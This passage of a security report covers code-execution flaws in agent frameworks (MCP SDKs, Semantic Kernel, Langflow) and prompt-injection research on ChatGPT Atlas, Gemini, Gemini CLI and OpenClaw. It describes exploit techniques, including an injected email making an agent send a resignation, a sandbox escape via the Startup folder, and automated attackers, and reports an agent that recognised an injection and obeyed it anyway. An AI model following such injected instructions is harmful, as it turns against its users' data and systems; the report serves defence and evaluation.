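The advisory names a repaired release for only one of the three patched projects, LiteLLM (version 1.83.7). According to the advisory, DocsGPT's official website has the fix, but the latest open-source version, 0.15.0, is vulnerable. The advisory still lists every version of Bisheng as affected, with a note that this will be updated. Anyone who runs their own copy of DocsGPT or Bisheng can check with the project whether a fixed version is available.

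The advisory adds CVEs for Flowise and for LangBot, a platform for chat bots. Letta fixed its hosted service without a CVE.

### The argument for a safer default

OX argues that thousands of developers have inherited a dangerous default from libraries they had reason to trust. In every supported language, the SDKs run whatever command they receive, and the code contains no warning for developers. LangChain's MCP adapter and FastMCP, a popular library for building servers, inherit this behaviour because they pass the command unchanged to the same function. OX says that developers aren't security engineers and that one change in the SDKs would do more than tens of thousands of separate repairs.

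The best evidence for this view is how often people make the mistake. Other researchers had separately reported similar flaws in LibreChat, WeKnora and Cursor, and in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. If even the people closest to the protocol can get this wrong, the interface is probably too easy to misuse.

OX gave Anthropic two suggestions. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list, or the SDK could refuse to run an arbitrary command unless the developer had set an option with a name like `allow_unsafe_command_execution`.

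### The argument that the function works as intended

Anthropic and LangChain told OX that this was expected behaviour. A local server is a program that a client has to start, and the SDK cannot distinguish a user's own script from a hostile one. A person who can edit the configuration on their own computer can usually run programs there anyway, so the function doesn't let them do anything new. By the same reasoning, nobody treats Python's standard function for starting programs as a vulnerability, although careless developers also connect it to web forms.

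Anthropic also said that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, Anthropic described the STDIO model as a secure default and said that developers were responsible for sanitising what they pass to it.

Several other suppliers rejected OX's reports, including Amazon, NVIDIA and the browser-agent project browser-use. OX groups their reasons into three. Some said their product is meant to let users run code, some said they only supply the connection, so developers who build on it are responsible, and others said the code runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data, although an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

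Anthropic did change its guidance. ITPro reports that the updated policy tells developers to use MCP adapters with caution, especially STDIO ones, and says they are responsible for securing their code. Model Context Protocol's current *Security Policy* states that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". It explains that a malicious server can already run any code because the client has started it, and that anyone who wants servers to have fewer privileges must isolate them. The policy covers attacks between a client and a server, but it doesn't directly address a stranger typing a command into a web form.

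### Who should make the launch safe

Anthropic's point about permission is convincing when an editor runs on the user's own computer, shows the change and waits for an answer. A Model Context Protocol proposal on one-click installation of local servers would require roughly that, by making the client show the whole command, with all its arguments and a warning, before running anything. But in a hosted application, the person who types the command may be the attacker and the machine's owner is never asked for permission, and nobody was asked in the Windsurf attack either.

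OX overstates its case as well. Its figure of 150 million downloads counts copies of software, many of which must be in applications that never let a stranger choose the command. *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, a review by Smimite, also finds the technical result narrower than the headline suggests.

A change to the SDKs would protect a project only after that project installed the new version, so the claim that it would protect every project instantly is also wrong. A strict default would then stop any application that starts a custom server until its developer listed the command.

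Some of the proposed changes would also be weak. OX has suggested adding a list of allowed commands to the SDKs, but its own attack on Flowise shows that listing program names isn't enough, since `npx` can run anything. The list would have to specify the allowed arguments too. A warning option, like the one LangChain added to PALChain, would protect nobody once a developer turned it on.

The developer who connects a form to the launch function is responsible for the resulting security hole, and is usually the only one who knows the form exists. But the SDK's maintainers could make this mistake much less likely with fairly little work. They could provide a function that starts a server by name, using a file that only the machine's administrator can edit, and use that function in all the official examples. Applications that need arbitrary commands could still call the old function. The written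 guidance Anthropic chose to rely on looks too weak, given how often warnings failed as repairs in Shen and colleagues' study.

### The July 2026 revision

A major revision of the specification on 28 July 2026 didn't settle the dispute. None of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) restricts which command a client may start over STDIO. Most concern servers that clients reach over a network.

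The largest change removes sessions. A server used to give each connection an identifier and could use it to keep track of earlier requests. Now every request includes all the protocol information the server needs, so any copy of a busy server can answer it. According to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), developers had been asking for this because it makes servers more reliable and easier to scale.

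Developers who need a server to remember something between calls now have to arrange it themselves. A tool can return a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in a later call. Because the handle passes through the model, a prompt injection could replace it with another customer's, so the server has to check on every call that the user is allowed to use it. Akamai, which sells security services, credits the revision with ending the hijacking of protocol sessions, but warns that developers must now build such protections themselves.

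The revision also deprecates Roots, a feature that let a client tell a server which folders to work in. Roots will keep working for at least twelve months, but the maintainers advise new projects to pass folders as tool arguments or in the server's configuration. The Git server accepted folders both ways but never compared the folder in the argument with the one in its configuration, so developers who follow this advice need to include that check.

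Some of the changes repair weaknesses in how clients log in. A client that connects to several services receives a temporary code from each service's authorization server and exchanges it for access. In a mix-up attack, a hostile authorization server tricks the client into sending it a code that came from a legitimate one. Clients must now compare the issuer named in the response with the one they expected before using the code. The protection is incomplete because authorization servers "should" include the issuer but don't have to, so clients can't always make this check. Clients also must not reuse credentials from one authorization server with another.

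Servers also can no longer initiate requests to the client. A server that needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, must instead ask for it in its reply to a tool call, and the client then repeats the call with the answer. The database company Supabase told the maintainers that this would let its tools ask before running a query that deletes data.

Requests over HTTP must now name the tool in a header as well as in the main message. A company can use the header to block particular tools at its network gateway, whatever the model calls. The server has to reject any request in which the header and the message name different tools, or an attacker could get a forbidden call past the gateway under a permitted name. Local servers don't receive these headers because they don't use HTTP, so a company has to control them on each machine. For local servers, OX recommends a sandbox and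 a fixed set of trusted commands.

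## Semantic Kernel and Langflow: related flaws and late patches

Microsoft fixed two critical flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework, about three months before it explained how to exploit them. Langflow's developers also fixed a critical flaw, but attackers were exploiting it four weeks before the fix appeared in an official release. That flaw closely resembled one the developers had fixed the year before.

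### A hotel search that ran code

*When Prompts Become Shells*, a post by Microsoft (2026), explains the first Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-26030, with the example of an agent that finds hotels. The agent keeps its records in the framework's In-Memory Vector Store, a small database that searches by similarity of meaning. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls `search_hotels` with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel filters out hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest.

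To build the filter, Semantic Kernel inserted the city into a line of Python, `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`, and passed the line to `eval`. The model was supposed to control only the text between the quotation marks. But a city value containing a quotation mark could end the text early, and Python would treat whatever followed as code. For example, the city `' or True or '` produces a filter that accepts every hotel.

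The developers had anticipated hostile code and checked the finished line before running it. The line had to be a single lambda expression (a small unnamed function) containing no names from a forbidden list, and it ran without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past all three restrictions. They put their code inside a lambda and used much the same technique as the last PALChain bypass, this time starting from an empty tuple, a basic value that exists even without the built-ins. Several of the names they used weren't on the forbidden list. One prompt was enough to start the Windows calculator on the machine running the agent.

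Unlike PALChain's filters, the repair relies mainly on allowed lists. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package has four layers:

- The filter may contain only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and and/or logic.
- It may call only functions on an allowed list.
- It may not use attributes that lead from a value to its class and on to other classes.
- The only name it may use on its own is its own variable, such as `x`, so it can't mention `os` or `eval`.

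The third layer is still a blocklist. The developers couldn't block every attribute, because a filter has to read some, such as `x.city`, but they could perhaps have allowed only the fields in the hotel records.

All four layers check the finished line and don't change how Semantic Kernel builds it. They stop an attacker from running code, but if the framework still inserts the city without neutralising quotation marks, the attacker may still be able to widen the search with `' or True or '`, which contains only permitted logic. This is harmless for hotels, but it would leak data from an agent that uses the filter to keep customers' records apart. Ordinary code that compares each record's city with the requested one would avoid both problems without `eval`. For anyone who can't upgrade, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) suggests not using the in-memory store in production.

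### A way out of the sandbox

The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in `SessionsPythonPlugin`, which is meant to make agents safer by running the model's Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own files, and helper functions copy files between it and the host, the machine on which the agent runs.

In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, a developer had accidentally labeled the download function `[KernelFunction]`, which offered it to the model as a tool. The model could then choose `localFilePath`, the path on the host where the function saves the file, and nothing checked that path.

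An attacker could exploit this in two steps. An injected instruction would make the agent write a script inside the sandbox, where it could do no harm. A second instruction would make it download the script to the host's Windows Startup folder, and Windows would run it the next time the user signed in. The sandbox still isolated the code as designed, but the developers had assumed that only their own code could move files out of it, and the label made that assumption false.

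Microsoft removed the label, so the model can no longer call the function, which ends this attack. It also added a check for calls from developers' own code, which might still pass along a path that the model wrote. The check works out the full path and compares it with a list of permitted folders.

In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could copy a user's login keys into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar path checks for uploads but describes them as opt-in.

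The records list different versions as safe. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), a copy of the first public entry, gives 1.70.0 as the fixed .NET version, whereas MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* and Microsoft's post give 1.71.0. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* also lists the Python package before 1.39.3 as affected, which Microsoft's instructions for this flaw don't mention. Python users who installed 1.39.4 to fix the hotel flaw would have been protected against this one too.

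Users who couldn't upgrade could write a function invocation filter, which inspects a tool's arguments before each call, to reject paths outside their own allowlist. Such a filter would also be a reasonable permanent precaution. Microsoft's general advice is to treat any argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

### The checkpoint flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework

The news site Forkast reports a third flaw, this one in the newer Microsoft Agent Framework. The framework can save checkpoints, which are snapshots of a session that a user can return to. An attacker could use a prompt injection to plant hostile data in a checkpoint, and the data would run as code when another user rewound the session. According to Forkast, Microsoft paid the researchers $10,000, patched the flaw before the framework's general release and issued no CVE.

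The closest first-hand evidence is Microsoft's (2026) release notes for version 1.0.1 of the Python package, published on 9 April. Pickle, Python's usual format for storing objects, can run code when a program loads the data. By default, the framework now restores only its own types and a fixed set of safe Python types from a checkpoint. Developers have to name any others, much as they do under LangChain's new default for stored objects.

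The notes describe this change as security hardening and don't mention a reported flaw. The version number also suggests that the first stable release was already out, which doesn't fit Forkast's order of events. The change may be a later addition to the patch or unrelated to it. If Forkast is right that there is no CVE, vulnerability scanners that rely on CVEs would not have warned anyone still running an old preview version.

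### Langflow's two routes to `exec`

Langflow's main purpose is to run code, so its developers can't simply remove `exec`. Users build a flow by connecting components on a screen, and each component contains Python that the server executes. Its security therefore depends on who is allowed to supply that code.

CVE-2025-3248, a 2025 flaw in Langflow, let anyone run commands on the server. Langflow had a route (an address on the server that handles one kind of request) for checking whether a component's code was valid. According to Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291*, the route checked the code by executing the function definitions in it. Python evaluates the default values of a function's arguments when it defines the function, so an attacker could put a command in a default value. Before version 1.3.0, the route didn't require a login.

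The developers added a login requirement. They could also have checked the syntax without running the code, which Python supports, but that would have caught fewer mistakes in users' components.

CVE-2026-33017 was on a different route, `build_public_tmp`. Langflow lets users publish a flow, such as a customer service chatbot, for visitors without accounts, so the route that starts a public flow can't require a login. It normally loads the saved flow from the database, but if a request included a flow in an optional field called `data`, the server built that flow instead. According to the finder's account on HackerNoon, the field was meant for logged-in users who want to test a change before saving it. On the public route, it let anyone send the server any Python code. The server ran the code while assembling the flow, so the attack worked even if the flow never started.

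GitHub's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), the advisory for this flaw, compares it with the 2025 one. The two attacks reached `exec` through different functions, but both ran a stranger's code without a login or a sandbox. So the first repair left the same pattern on another route. The developers couldn't require a login this time, because that would have broken public flows. The advisory recommends removing the `data` field from the public route so that visitors can run only what the owner saved.

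Requiring a login was also a fragile fix for the 2025 flaw. According to the same advisory, Langflow had an automatic login setting, on by default, that gave an administrator's token to anyone who asked for one. On a server with that setting on, a stranger could presumably get a token and use the repaired route as before.

### Variant analysis

Variant analysis is the search for flaws similar to a known one. An analyst studies the patch to work out what made the old code dangerous and describes the cause in general terms. The analyst then looks for other code that fits the description, by reading or with a search tool such as CodeQL, and tests each match.

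The researcher who found CVE-2026-33017 starts every audit by looking at what the developers have already fixed. In Langflow, this led the researcher to two build routes in the same file. Both accepted the `data` field and passed it to the same code, but only one required a login.

Most uses of `exec` in Langflow are legitimate, so searching for all of them would have been nearly useless. Levin (2026) makes this point about ordinary security scanners in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*. His company's tool found the same flaw by tracing what a request without a login could reach. Levin published his post on 10 February, 15 days before the other finder reported the flaw to Langflow. If the two worked separately, the flaw can't have been very hard to find, and an attacker who had studied the 2025 patch could have found it too.

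Langflow also repeated its 2025 mistake in its AI assistant, which writes components with a language model. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873*, the server executed the generated code in order to validate it. An attacker who could use the assistant and influence the model's output could run code on the server.

To fix a flaw in how it handled file names, Langflow had added a check on the name in the web address. Uploads carry the file name in a different part of the request, so they skipped the check, and the storage code had no check of its own. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-33309*, a logged-in attacker could therefore write files anywhere on the server. A check in the storage code would have covered every route that saves a file.

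OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) describes strangers running Python through the public route, `build_public_tmp`, in Langflow versions before 1.9.2. It may be a second report of CVE-2026-33017, since the two descriptions are very similar. But if the version numbers are right, the first repair of this route was incomplete.

Langflow then had a function meant to block components that run code from public flows. It used a list of forbidden components, but Rapid7 reports that the list omitted several agents that can execute code. A list of allowed components would have excluded those agents by default.

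| Langflow flaw | What went wrong | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Validation executed strangers' code | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | The public route accepted a stranger's flow | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-33873 | Validation executed the model's code | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-33309 | Uploads skipped the file name check | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-48519 | The public route ran code sent in a request | 1.9.2 |
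| CVE-2026-13448 | The list of forbidden components was incomplete | Later than 1.10.1 |

Microsoft handled one variant better. Semantic Kernel's download and upload functions lacked the same path check, and Microsoft fixed both when it repaired the plugin.

### A release without the fix

Langflow's developers merged the fix for CVE-2026-33017 on 10 March 2026, 13 days after the report, which is close to the median of 11 days in Shen and colleagues' study. But most users install an official release or a container image, and neither contained the fix yet.

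Langflow's release notes suggested that version 1.8.2 contained the fix, and both NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. Langflow's own advisory named version 1.9.0, which didn't exist yet. In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software security company JFrog, couldn't find the fix among the changes in 1.8.2. They then ran a public exploit against that version, and it worked on both the Python package and the official Docker image.

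The day before the JFrog post, some users asked Langflow for a Docker image of 1.8.2 so that they could upgrade, and Langflow supplied one. A company that installed it would have marked the flaw as fixed, but its server would still have been open to attack.

Langflow's maintainers confirmed the mistake, and the GitHub database now lists 1.8.2 as vulnerable. Version 1.9.0 reached Python's package index on 14 April, according to the security company Penligent. Until then, the only fixed version was a nightly build, an automatic snapshot of unfinished code, which many companies would hesitate to run in production.

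### The first attacks

Within hours of the advisory, the cloud security company Sysdig set up honeypots, deliberately vulnerable servers that record attacks. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the advisory to 20:05 UTC on 17 March and the first attack to 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours later. At 20:55, an attacker began copying the server's environment variables, which on a real server often include database passwords and API keys for model providers.

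In the first 48 hours, attacks on the honeypots came from six network addresses. Four sent identical test code and probably belonged to one operator with a scanner. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. The honeypots can't show how many real servers the attackers broke into. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities between 19 March, when Sysdig noted that it wasn't listed, and 26 March, when Engelberg and Ouzan noted that it was.

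The 20-hour figure may overstate the attackers' speed. Sysdig writes that no public exploit existed at the time, but Levin had outlined the attack request five weeks earlier. The finder also says Langflow published its own advisory on 16 March, a day before the entry in GitHub's database.

PraisonAI, another agent framework, had even less time. SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* reports that a scanner probed a Sysdig honeypot for the PraisonAI flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes after disclosure. SecureW2 says the flaw was exploited in under four hours, but a probe may only test whether a server is vulnerable, so the timing isn't directly comparable to that of the data theft from the Langflow honeypot.

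The dates for CVE-2026-33017 show three separate delays, in repairing the code, in releasing the repair and in installing it:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Levin publishes the flaw | |
| 25 February | The second finder reports it to Langflow | |
| 10 March | Developers merge the repair | Repair: 13 days after the report |
| 17 March | GitHub's database publishes the advisory | |
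| 18 March | First attack on a honeypot | Attack: 20 hours after the advisory |
| 26 March | JFrog shows that 1.8.2 is still vulnerable | |
| 14 April | Langflow releases 1.9.0 | Release: 35 days after the repair |
| About 4 May | Half of organisations have installed it, at a typical pace | Installation: 20 days after the release |

The last row is an estimate based on Sysdig's figure of about 20 days for the median time organisations take to deploy a patch. At that pace, half of them would still have been vulnerable nearly seven weeks after the first attack. Sysdig sells tools that detect attacks on running systems, so it has a reason to stress slow patching. But patching Langflow may take even longer, since data science teams often run it outside their company's normal update process.

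### What an advisory tells each side

Defenders need to know which versions are vulnerable, which route to block and what an attack looks like in their logs, but the same details help attackers. GitHub's advisory names the route and the field, traces every function leading to `exec`, and currently includes a complete working exploit.

Publishing less would also have had drawbacks. Langflow first closed the advisory without publishing it, and the finder had to explain that GitHub's Dependabot service wouldn't alert projects that use Langflow without a CVE. Engelberg and Ouzan could test version 1.8.2 because an exploit was public, and without that test users might have trusted the wrong version for longer. Secrecy would have given only limited protection, because the repaired code was public from 10 March.

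Langflow's bigger mistake was to publish the details 28 days before it had a fixed release. Microsoft did better by releasing its fix first. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* dates the fixed version of Semantic Kernel to 10 February and the public advisory to 19 February. GitLab's copy of that advisory is only a few lines long and names the component, the safe version and a workaround. Microsoft explained the bypass on 7 May, after users had had almost three months to upgrade.

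Other open-source projects can follow the same order and withhold the exploit for a few weeks after the release. If attacks start before the release is ready, the maintainers should immediately publish a warning with a workaround. Langflow's users, for example, could have blocked the public route at their firewall, as Sysdig recommends. This would have disabled their public chatbots, but that is much less harmful than a stranger controlling the server.

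### After the release

Some owners leave old servers online for a long time. Bansal's *Unauthenticated RCE Flaw in Langflow Actively Exploited, No Patch Available* reports attacks on another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-5027, with about 7,000 Langflow servers exposed to the internet. His summary calls the flaw unpatched, which would mean that owners had no fix to install. If a fix did exist, the problem was that they had not installed it. In either case, automatic login made matters worse by letting attackers reach the vulnerable route without an account.

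Installing a patch also doesn't undo an attack that has already happened. Microsoft advises Semantic Kernel users to search the machine's records for the period between first deploying a vulnerable version and replacing it. An agent that suddenly started a command shell, or saved a script in the Startup folder, suggests an attack. Anyone who finds this should treat the machine as compromised and replace every password and key that the agent could reach. Sysdig recommends replacing the keys on any publicly exposed Langflow server, even without signs of an attack, which seems sensible given how quickly the attackers went for the keys.

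Users avoid these problems when maintainers find a flaw before release. Microsoft (2026) found one in AutoGen Studio, another of its agent tools, that let a malicious web page use the agent's browser to reach a privileged service on the same machine. Microsoft fixed it during development, and the affected code never appeared in a release on the Python Package Index.

Langflow's users have to keep updating. Safe Security's *CVE-2026-9198* describes a later flaw, also in CISA's catalogue, and relays the advice to install version 1.10.1 or later and turn off automatic login. But users who stopped at 1.10.1 were still exposed to the flaw in the list of forbidden components.

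## ChatGPT Atlas and Gemini CLI: when the flaw lies in the model's response

Langflow's developers could trace an attack to one field in a request and remove the field. When an agent obeys a sentence in a stranger's email, there is no equivalent code to remove. The model's developer can instead train it to ignore that sentence and others like it, as OpenAI and Google both do with attacks that their own software finds. Retraining has made Google's model harder to trick, but the measured improvement depends heavily on who writes the attacks for the retest.

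### The automated attacker behind Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types much as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update to this agent, made after OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. The update included a retrained model and stronger safeguards around it.

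The attacker is itself a language model. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for injections that made the browser agent carry out a harmful task so that it learned to produce more of them. Such a task can take dozens of steps, and it is often unclear until the end of the run whether the attack worked. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can handle such late and infrequent rewards.

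The attacker can also test a draft in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker gets better feedback than a criminal would.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, treats its instructions as the user's own and sends the chief executive a letter of resignation.

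OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against successful attacks, giving priority to those that the current version fails to resist. It also studies records of the attacks for weaknesses outside the model. The findings may lead to better monitoring, different safety instructions in the prompt or new restrictions in the surrounding system. OpenAI can use attacks by real criminals in the same way.

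Installing the fix was the easy part because OpenAI rolled out the retrained agent to all Atlas users itself, whereas Langflow's fix depended on thousands of separate owners to install it.

### Missing figures

OpenAI says its attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. But it doesn't report the attack success rate before or after the retraining, the number of attacks, or the time from discovery to repair. It also doesn't say whether the retrained agent refuses more legitimate requests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the risk the update removed.

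OpenAI has good reason to keep the attacks private, but publishing a success rate would help users much more than attackers. Its later reporting was also thin. According to a comparison by the news site VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (a safety report that accompanies the model) covers injection only through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and reports a single score based on known attacks.

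OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely, and compares it to scams. It advises users to stay logged out of sites the agent doesn't need, give the agent narrow tasks, and read its confirmation requests carefully. These precautions limit the damage when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

### Google's figures for Gemini

Google published much more. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether an email or calendar invitation could make Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker. The attacker didn't know the data or the earlier conversation, so the same attack text had to work across hundreds of invented conversations.

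The tests used three automated attackers. Actor-Critic has one model write attacks and another suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random-looking fragments to an attack and keeps those that make success more likely. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. In every setting, at least one of the three succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of conversations. Finding a highly successful attack text cost less than $10.

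Google then used attacks like these to train Gemini 2.5. For each successful attack, the team created an example of a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt and keeping only answers that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. They trained the model on these examples and also applied reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the training generalized.

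| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, though Google describes this as a reduction of about 47%. Beam Search almost stopped working, even on the calendar. On the calendar, the retraining hardly affected TAP, which writes in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly explains the smaller gains against ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better can also be better at following an attacker's.

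Shi and colleagues also ran 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Without further tests, the team writes, it would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. Rerunning old attacks, like rerunning the original proof of concept for a code flaw, is only the start of a proper retest.

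The team also tested a simple defence. They placed a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, compared with 94.6% with retraining alone. Combining the two lowered it to 6.2%. But the warning also interferes when a user wants the agent to share private information, such as sending a passport number to a hotel.

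The low success rates may also overstate how well the defence works. In 8 of 24 combinations of attacker and defence on Gemini 2.0, attacks developed against the defended model did worse than attacks developed against the undefended one. In those cases, the attacker had clearly missed a more effective attack, so a low success rate can result from a search that got stuck as well as from a strong defence.

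All of these tests were on the model alone, and Google's products have additional safeguards.

### AgentDojo and VeriGrey

Outsiders can look for attacks on a company's model even though they can't retrain it. VeriGrey, the fuzzer that treats a new sequence of tool calls as a sign of new behaviour, looks for indirect prompt injection attacks. AgentVigil and MUZZLE are other automated attack tools.

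Zhang and colleagues first tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. It has 97 tasks from honest users, such as managing a calendar or making a payment. It also lists malicious tasks for each setting, with a handwritten check for whether the agent carried them out. The tester can plant attack text in places an outsider could plausibly reach, such as emails and web pages.

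VeriGrey starts with a stock attack. If the attack fails but makes the agent call tools in a new order, VeriGrey keeps the text and creates variants of it. It makes more variants of a text that led the agent to a new tool, a new step from one tool to another or a new sequence. A language model writes the variants, which are meant to make the malicious task look like a necessary part of the user's request. Zhang and colleagues call this context bridging.

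The VeriGrey paper compares its tool with a black-box fuzzer, giving each up to 100 runs per user task. With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey got the agent to carry out 70.7% of the malicious tasks, compared with 37.7% for the black-box fuzzer. The 33% gain in the paper's abstract is therefore in percentage points, and the rate nearly doubled. The gain was 10.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.1 with Qwen-3. A malicious task counts if it succeeds even once, so these figures aren't comparable with Google's. The researchers wrote the black-box fuzzer themselves, modelling it on AgentVigil, because AgentVigil's code wasn't available.

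Most of the gain came from the wording. Removing context bridging lowered VeriGrey's rate from 70.7% to 44.0%, while removing the feedback from tool calls lowered it only to 59.6%. The feedback mattered more for hard tasks, where removing it lowered the rate from 43.3% to 21.6%. Hard tasks often take many steps, so the fuzzer can build on a partial success.

The team then added defences to the GPT-4.1 agent on about a third of the benchmark:

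| Defence | Black-box fuzzer's success | VeriGrey's success | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 17.4% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Put markers around outside text | 36.4% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Stop if a classifier detects an injection | 5.2% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Limit the agent to tools chosen in advance | 12.8% | 17.4% | 81.7% |

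Repeating the user's request blocked more than half of the black-box fuzzer's attacks but almost none of VeriGrey's, so a developer who tested only with the black-box fuzzer would overestimate this defense. The classifier worked better but ruined many ordinary tasks. The best defense was to have the model list the tools it needed before it read any outside content, and then block all others. This can't stop an attack that needs only the tools on the list.

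### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. Zhang and colleagues asked it to fix a bug and then check the result with an outside security scanner, which was an MCP server that the attacker controlled. They set ten malicious goals, such as stealing login keys or changing system files, and allowed 50 runs for each group of five. VeriGrey achieved nine of the ten goals, and the black-box fuzzer achieved six. The agent could take any action without asking the user, and a careful user who was asked might have stopped some of these attacks.

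The three goals that only VeriGrey achieved involved files outside the project folder. Many of Gemini CLI's tools can reach only that folder, but its command-line tool has no such limit. The attacks started with the model's response and reached the outside files through this gap in the permissions. Google could close the gap in code, even if the model remained just as easy to fool.

Limiting the agent to tools chosen in advance cut VeriGrey's successes to five and the black-box fuzzer's to three. One of those three was a goal the black-box fuzzer had missed without the limit. The limit can hardly have made the attack easier, so this was probably chance. With only ten goals and one bug to fix, a difference of one or two successes means little.

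OpenClaw is a personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. Users extend it with skills, which combine a script with written instructions, and anyone with a GitHub account can publish one. The team took ten malicious skills from the public registry. As published, only one of the ten worked, whichever of three models ran the agent. After VeriGrey rewrote the skills, using up to 20 runs for each, ten worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

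Some of the rewritten skills presented the malicious step as ordinary setup. In one case, the agent noted that the instructions were probably an attack and carried them out anyway. A model that can detect an attack therefore still needs something to stop it from following the attacker's instructions.

Zhang and colleagues don't mention reporting these results to Google or to OpenClaw's developers, and they describe no repair.

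### The arithmetic of a retest

Suppose a developer retrains an agent, attacks it 300 times and sees no success. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If no attack succeeds in testing, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the attack success rate. At a rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer needs a rate below about 0.05%, which takes about 5,800 tests without a success to demonstrate.

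Even this assumes that the tests are independent, which they rarely are. The developer may have run ten attack texts 30 times each. If each text nearly always works or nearly always fails, those 300 runs give little more information than ten tests. Ten independent tests without a successful attack are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results that show this kind of dependence. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Presumably attacks nearly always fail on some test cases and soon succeed on others. A developer who happened to test only the resistant cases would see no successful attacks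 and learn little about the rest.

The calculation also assumes that real attackers use the same kinds of attack as the developer, but an adaptive attacker keeps rewriting the text to get past the defence. Testing Gemini 2.5 with the old attacks would have given a success rate of 18%, although TAP could find a text that worked 94.6% of the time in one setting. Thousands more old attacks would have made the 18% figure more precise, but it still wouldn't have shown how often an adaptive attacker could succeed. After a repair, the developer has to run the whole search again on the new version.

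### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Many published defences had never been tested against such a search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of them, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

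Their automated attacks work in a loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores the results, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The team used several versions of this method, including reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. They also held a competition with over 500 human attackers.

Two of the defences, repeating the user's request and marking off text by its source, were also used against VeriGrey. The success rate was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the adaptive search raised it above 95% for both defences. One successful text presented the malicious task as something the agent had to do before it could help the user, much like context bridging. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the agent treats the malicious task as part of that request.

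Some defences train the model on known attacks, as Google did. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including three of this kind, and found that none was robust.

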